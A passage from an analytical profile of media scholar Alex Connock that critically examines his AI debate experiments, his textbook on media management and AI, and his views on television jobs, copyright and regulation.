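The training data also points to Facebook's model. According to the release notes, Megatron-11b was trained on the same text as RoBERTa, an earlier Facebook model. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) lists that text, and the numbers match those in the article, but two of the descriptions do not.

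| Connock and Stephen's description | The data that Liu and colleagues list |
|---|---|
| The whole of English Wikipedia | English Wikipedia and a collection of books, 16GB |
| 63 million English news articles, 2016–19 | The same, 76GB |
| 38GB of "Reddit discourse" | 38GB of web pages that Reddit users had linked to |
| A "huge number of creative commons sources" | 31GB of story-like web pages from Common Crawl |

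The Reddit error is the more important. This part of the data, a public dataset called OpenWebText, contained text from web pages linked on Reddit, not Reddit discussions. Its compilers used Reddit only to choose the pages, taking those whose links had at least three upvotes from users. Connock and Stephen joked that Reddit's discourse must have been "a pretty depressing read", but Wakefield reported "public Reddit posts and comments" as the source, and Dawson put Reddit in the headline. Readers could easily conclude that the model's pessimistic output about AI came from Reddit users' comments.

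The last row may come from a misread abbreviation. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, often appears in lists of training data as "CC", which is also short for Creative Commons, a set of licences for sharing work.

### Shakespeare, Wilde, Churchill and Mrs Bennet

The motion for the diploma's second AI debate, in June 2022, was that AI would soon create most of the world's content, a subject closer to Connock's earlier career in television. The speeches this time imitated Shakespeare, Oscar Wilde, Winston Churchill and Mrs Bennet from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*.

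Connock and Stephen explained in *We taught an AI to impersonate Shakespeare and Oscar Wilde* how they made the impersonations. Marina Petrova and Bruce Amick, of the New York agency Intentful, trained a model on about 100,000 words for each writer. This extra training, usually called fine-tuning, makes the model more likely to use a writer's typical words and phrases. The organisers then asked for a particular scene or speech. For Wilde, they requested a play in which characters discuss the motion, without naming a play or characters. The model used Algernon, Gwendolyn and Lady Bracknell from *The Importance of Being Earnest* and added a new character called Sir Richard.

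As in the first debate, the organisers asked for both sides of the argument and got them. One imitation Shakespeare speech said that machines would never surpass human art. In another, the speaker looked forward to leaving "the dreary work to be done by glove", where "glove" seems to stand for "hand" because it rhymes with "love". The imitation Churchill called AI "a grave threat to our society", while the imitation Lady Bracknell said that AI's takeover of content was inevitable and that she could not see what the fuss was about.

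Connock and Stephen, the organisers, said the AI's Shakespearean verse was in iambic pentameter, which has five beats to a line. A member of the American Dialect Society's mailing list pointed out that their opening example has four. Some lines from another speech come closer to five.

Connock and Stephen also took Mrs Bennet's recommendation of AI as a way to make her daughters more attractive to husbands as a reminder that bias in training data produces bias in the output. The general point is sound, but this is a poor example. The organisers had asked the model to write like Austen's Mrs Bennet, a comic character obsessed with marrying off her daughters, so a good imitation should have included marriage advice. The same attitudes would be better evidence if they appeared in a speech that wasn't meant to imitate her.

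The debate came just as Google suspended an engineer who had claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient. Connock rejected the idea that his own imitations showed sentience. In its report of the event, Saïd Business School quoted him as saying that AI was not being creative but "merely statistically exploring training datasets", and that the same prompt gives a different answer each time. This description is much more accurate than "forms its own views", which he and Stephen had written six months earlier. It is still slightly imprecise, because a language model calculates each next token from its parameters and does not search its training data as it writes.

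Reactions to the speeches were mixed. Stealth Optional's *Dead Authors debate at Oxford via AI resurrection* reported that Churchill was the most convincing of the four. Yaffe (2022), in *The computer-generated Jane Austen*, admired the technical skill but found the results "clunky and vapid". Yaffe also noticed that the university's human-written press release had misspelled Austen's name.

The article's full title referred to what the experiment "revealed about sentience". A software engineer who writes the blog Shakespeare Geek objected in a post, *AI Shakespeare*, that the experiment revealed nothing about sentience, and asked to see the organisers' prompts and the AI's responses. When the World Economic Forum reprinted the article as *We taught an AI system to impersonate Shakespeare and Oscar Wilde*, the title ended with "here's what happened" instead.

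The engineer's request was reasonable, because Connock and Stephen gave the wording of only the Wilde prompt and did not say how many attempts they had made. They wrote that the Shakespeare model had at one point started producing sonnets. If each attempt comes out differently, the organisers can pick the best, and the published speeches may be much better than the model's usual output.

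## Books, essays and public statements on AI

Connock was writing about algorithms nearly two years before his book on AI came out. On 8 January 2021 Saïd Business School published "How to train your algorithm", the first of his three-part series of predictions for the media. He had already argued more broadly in *It's The Algorithm, Stupid*, a chapter he wrote in late 2020 for a book about Britain's response to the pandemic, that nobody could understand business, politics or the media in the 2020s without understanding algorithms, and that British universities were barely teaching them.

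He named the recommendation engine, the software that picks what a viewer sees next, as one danger. He wrote that YouTube's could serve one conspiracy video after another, and that YouTube earned advertising money from the repeat viewing. Someone who fell for anti-vaccine material might then get claims about 5G masts without looking for them.

One of his film school students had tested a milder kind of steering by setting up 48 Netflix profiles with different tastes. Netflix's own productions filled more than half of what the profiles were shown, though they made up barely 3% of the library. Some of the gap may reflect what subscribers like, since a new original series is often more popular than an old film.

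The chapter's most detailed example is the algorithm that decided A-level grades in 2020, when the pandemic stopped pupils from sitting these school-leaving exams. Connock prints the formula for larger groups of pupils, which simplifies to

P = C + r × (q − p).

P is the share of a school's pupils who get a certain grade, such as an A, and C is the share who got it over the previous three years. The regulator used pupils' earlier exam results to predict what share of this year's group (q) and of the previous groups (p) would get the grade. The fraction of pupils with earlier results on record is r.

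Suppose 10% of past pupils got an A, the predictions are 25% for this year and 20% for previous years, and r is 0.8. Then P is 10% + 0.8 × (25% − 20%), or 14%. In a group of 50, seven pupils get an A, even if their teachers thought 15 deserved one. Small groups kept their teachers' grades, so the downgrades fell mainly on large state schools and sixth-form colleges. The government abandoned the results after four days.

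Connock's remedy, which was to teach across university faculties and perhaps add coding to every degree, is a poor fit for this example. The formula would fit in a spreadsheet and was not machine-learned from data. Britain also had people who could have improved it. By Connock's account, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help but objected to the confidentiality agreement. More coding lessons would not have removed that objection or changed the government's wish to hold down grade inflation.

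He then wrote about extremism. Saïd Business School's *Publications finder* lists two of his chapters linking AI with insurgency. "If You Don't Fight Like Hell" takes its title from Donald Trump's speech before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The other chapter's title calls AI and extremist content "a recipe for insurgency". Connock also wrote "Adversarial Networks: the first AI War" for a book on reporting the war in Ukraine. Its title plays on generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one neural network makes fake images and another is trained to detect them.

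### A textbook twelve days before ChatGPT

Connock has explained why he wrote *Media Management and Artificial Intelligence*. In Saïd Business School's *Here's one AI made earlier* (2022), he wrote that textbooks about an industry built on newsprint and cable television were redundant because of AI. In an interview for the broadcasting trade organisation IBC, he told John Maxwell Hobbs that he had noticed while teaching that most textbooks had "a rather 1980s vision" and ignored recommendation algorithms, which he thought determined who the biggest media companies were. He did not say in either account what first interested him in AI, which he had already discussed in his 2018 thesis.

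The idea was hard to sell in 2020, when Routledge sent his proposal to anonymous professors of media and business. He remembered them asking what the two subjects had to do with each other. The book came out on 18 November 2022, according to Arab Media & Society's *Book Review*, 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Routledge's *Media Management and Artificial Intelligence* page describes a text for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates, with case studies from ten countries. Its 19 chapters are in four parts:

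- **Principles:** media business models and the basic tools of AI
- **Platforms:** games, social networks, streaming services, broadcasters and digital publishers
- **Producers:** scripted, entertainment and factual programmes, marketing content, online creators and music
- **Pioneers:** podcasts, esports, the metaverse and the future of the business

Connock applies the same value creation model to all 14 sectors. The model covers a product's development, production, distribution and monetisation, so a student can compare a games company with a news site stage by stage.

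### Factual television in four stages

In *British TV and AI* (2024), Connock applied the model to British television. He drew on dozens of interviews and meetings with broadcasters, producers and others, but kept the details confidential, so readers can't check who told him what. Several of his examples come from factual programmes.

| Stage | Use of AI |
|---|---|
| Development | A producer asks a language model for 20 documentary ideas, compares them with past programmes and prepares a pitch |
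| Production | The BBC's Springwatch team uses machine learning to identify animals on camera and find interesting clips of nesting birds |
| Distribution | The BBC adds editors' guidance to automated recommendations, so that viewers don't go down a "rabbit hole" |
| Monetisation | Broadcasters analyse their audience data, and may be able to sell their archives as training data for AI |

A flaw in the development example is that if a producer tests new ideas against the record of old documentaries, those most like past hits will tend to score best. Yet Connock complains in the same article that British broadcasters rely on old formats, with ITV reviving Celebrity Big Brother and the BBC reviving Gladiators.

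He cites a study by the editing company EditCloud, which found that AI tools could cut post-production costs by about 30%. He calls this promising, since post-production can take 30–40% of a programme's budget. The cut would then save 9–12% of the whole budget. On a documentary costing £160,000 an hour, the average Ten Alps gave in 2005, it would save £14,400 to £19,200 an hour, which is useful but would not transform the business.

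Connock also suggested that Channel 5 could make a programme travelling along Britain's lost railways, using AI-generated pictures of the vanished trains and tracks. The programme would be cheap to make, but viewers of a factual programme would need to know which pictures were invented.

He mainly concludes from the model that AI reached the later stages first. It came into recommendations around 2009, editing and effects from about 2017, and development only in 2022, with the new image and text generators. This is a useful rough history, although his account of how it began has changed. He told Hobbs about a Netflix competition for the best recommendation algorithm as if it had made the company rich, but by 2024 he was pointing out that Netflix never used the winning entry.

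The article's subtitle, "explore and exploit", comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The system has to choose between its best option so far (exploiting) and others that might be better (exploring). If a streaming service's best title gets 20 clicks per 100 showings and untested titles average five, showing untested titles 10% of the time yields 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5 clicks per 100. The service loses 1.5 clicks per 100 showings but may find a better title.

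Connock thought British television was now exploring and exploiting in this way with AI. The comparison is loose, because a streaming service can learn from millions of clicks a day, while a broadcaster may wait a year or more to find out whether one series worked.

### How the book has aged

Hicham Chafik, a doctoral student in Rabat, reviewed the book for Arab Media & Society. Chafik praised its use of one model throughout and its mix of statistics and interviews, and thought it still held up despite the pace of change. But none of the case studies came from the Middle East and North Africa, and Chafik wanted more discussion of the ethical problems.

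Chafik also described the book as an attempt to assess how far "AI is really the change agent of the media industry". According to Routledge, a language model produced that line when asked about the book's subject. The model's answer, like the speeches at the Oxford Union, is not evidence that the claim is true.

The claim has held up anyway. Putting AI at the centre of a general media textbook looked odd to the professors in 2020 but obvious by early 2023. Some of the details have held up less well. The chapter list describes the metaverse, a shared virtual world, as not yet existing but gaining momentum, and the industry's attention soon moved to generative AI. In his essay about the book, Connock counted Nvidia among the biggest media companies because of its games chips, but it has since grown mainly by selling chips for AI.

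The essay also attributed the new text and image tools to generative adversarial networks, an explanation that was already out of date. Stable Diffusion and Dall-E 2 used diffusion, in which a network learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. The text generators were language models, like Megatron.

Connock wrote that a second edition would need to cover quantum computing, but Routledge still lists the first. His next two books were about live events (2024) and entrepreneurship in media (2025). In the last of his January 2021 essays for Saïd Business School, he had predicted that live events would boom after lockdown, with AI personalising the experience. The boom came, but he was too optimistic in forecasting that by the middle of the decade audiences would be able to watch a concert from any angle, using video from thousands of phones.

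### Jobs and synthetic performers

Connock has become less reassuring about jobs in television. He told Hobbs that AI would probably bring different jobs, not fewer. He said the internet had increased the number of people working in media by turning every local council and plumbing supplies company into a media producer.

In August 2023 he wrote in the trade magazine Broadcast that AI would not take "the really creative jobs any time soon". He argued that human work must have something special about it, because AI models got worse when developers trained them on text that other models had written. This doesn't follow, because text can be bad training material and still entertain people. Developers have also since trained strong models partly on synthetic text that they generated and filtered for the purpose.

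His message was harsher at TellyCast's Digital Content Forum in November 2025. According to Drop Media's *AI's real challenge for humans* (2025), he told the audience that AI could make endless "pretty good" content for nothing, and would outdo anyone whose work was less than great. He advised people to think of themselves as "luxury goods".

That may be good advice for a gifted producer, but most people in any trade are not exceptional, and few customers pay for luxury. It also weakens his earlier argument from the internet, because the new work at councils and plumbing suppliers was mostly cheap, routine video, the kind AI can most easily take over. His thesis had described software making thousands of pizza adverts.

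Connock has used The Queen's Gambit, Netflix's drama about a female chess champion, to show what people can still do better than AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Bela Bajaria, who helped to commission the series, had both argued that data would not have suggested it. But the series is based on a 1983 novel by Walter Tevis, so software searching old novels for ideas could have found it. Predicting whether it would be a hit was harder, and human commissioners often get that wrong too.

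Connock also reports an argument that people and AI should work together in television because the two together beat either one alone at chess. This was once true, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

He is most enthusiastic about synthetic performers, which he told Hobbs could radically change television entertainment. His favourite example is an experiment by the computer scientist Joon Sung Park, in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated village. With very little instruction, they went to work and to parties, or stayed away if they were too tired. Connock thought this was almost a ready-made reality show. In 2024, the American version of The Circle, a format from the British company Studio Lambert, included an AI character.

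At TellyCast he proposed an AI version of the gardening presenter Alan Titchmarsh. Viewers could talk to it on a tablet while watching the real Titchmarsh on television, and it would redesign their gardens and earn commission on the products it recommended. The idea resembles the e-commerce video in his doctorate, except that viewers would talk to an AI instead of using a button.

Performers have reasons to be less keen. In his 2022 essay, Connock noted that actors' unions were complaining about lost voice work and about software that made actors' voices say things they had never said. He later wrote that imitations of David Attenborough's voice had spread without permission. That objection would be answered if Titchmarsh consented and received a share of the income, but viewers would still be taking advice from software that made money from their purchases.

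### Broadcasters and the cost of standing still

Connock thinks British broadcasters should have led the world in streaming, and he blames the Competition Commission. In 2009 it blocked Project Kangaroo, a joint streaming service planned by BBC Worldwide, ITV and Channel 4, as a threat to competition. Connock calls this reasoning incorrect because the real competition was global, and says Britain ended up with several services too small to compete worldwide.

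He has a point, but it is easier to see in hindsight, since Netflix did not launch in Britain until 2012. Even with permission to merge, Kangaroo would have needed foreign rights, a great deal of money and a good recommendation system to match Netflix.

Connock doesn't want broadcasters to miss out on AI as well. "Stop AI is not a viable strategy," he said at TellyCast, because a company that stopped would give its competitors a cost advantage. He said that a year earlier television companies had often kept their AI teams in the basement, and that some Hollywood studios now put them outside the chief executive's office.

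He also complained that "the lawyer sitting in the corner" often held companies back, and advised producers to tell the lawyer that a business has to take risks to survive. But in 2024 he had himself reported the lawyers' concern that a producer may not have clear rights to a programme made with a tool that was trained on material without permission. Some developers promise to cover copyright claims, but the television lawyers he interviewed were sceptical about relying on those promises.

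### Copyright

Connock's tone on copyright has changed a great deal. In 2022 he wrote that AI systems were not yet replacing artists, "but they are ripping them off". His example was Greg Rutkowski, the artist whom users of image generators imitated most. Rutkowski was unhappy that developers had trained the generators on his work. Three years later, at TellyCast, Connock criticised the "facile thinking" of people who say "they're just ripping off our content".

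He called the creative industries' demands "ludicrous" and said the government could not agree to them. He argued that countries around the world were investing in AI, that Britain was "in a geopolitical fight for our lives" and must not lose it, and that the country could not send all the AI companies away.

Copyright law is national, so a developer that dislikes British rules can train its models abroad. Britain might then lose the investment while its artists still get nothing.

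But a government can require payment without driving AI companies away, and Connock's own 2024 article shows that they sometimes pay. OpenAI had agreed to pay the publisher Axel Springer, reportedly tens of millions of euros, and Apple had reportedly paid Shutterstock for photographs. Connock thought large British rights holders might find similar opportunities, and that video made by people before the AI era could become more valuable. Their bargaining position depends on being able to refuse, because developers would have much less reason to buy a licence if they could use the archives for free.

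Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, are more sceptical of the economic case for AI. In *Expert Comment*, they were responding to AI companies' warnings about existential risk, not to the copyright dispute. They argued that the public funds and fuels the technology and should demand more than promises of economic growth. By that standard, Connock would need to show what artists and the public would get in return for weaker copyright protection, as well as what Britain might lose by insisting on strong protection.

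According to St Hugh's College, Connock regularly works with global media companies on their relationship with AI. That work could make him more inclined to favour its adoption, but his view of copyright is unlikely to please clients who own large archives.

### AI risk and regulation

Media companies and their audiences already face most of the risks Connock discusses. He told Hobbs that the data behind AI tools was "incredibly biased", and that unless it changed, AI could undo broadcasters' progress on race and gender. In his 2022 essay, he mentioned research in which people could not tell synthetic faces from real ones and trusted the synthetic ones more. He connected this with disinformation and fake LinkedIn profiles that marketing agencies had used to find customers.

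Connock's clearest views on regulation are about particular decisions, such as the veto of Kangaroo and the copyright demands. In both cases he wanted fewer restrictions on companies. In Oxford Tea Talks' *Media and AI* (2025), he and the philosopher Carissa Véliz discussed regulation more broadly, along with ownership and quality in the media.

In November 2023 Connock chaired a University of Oxford panel, *Is the existential threat of AI overhyped?*, with experts in ethics, public policy and engineering. The event listing does not include his own answer. At TellyCast he described AI as full of opportunity but "pretty dystopian as well". In his essays and reported talks, he does not estimate the chance of a catastrophe or take a position on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.
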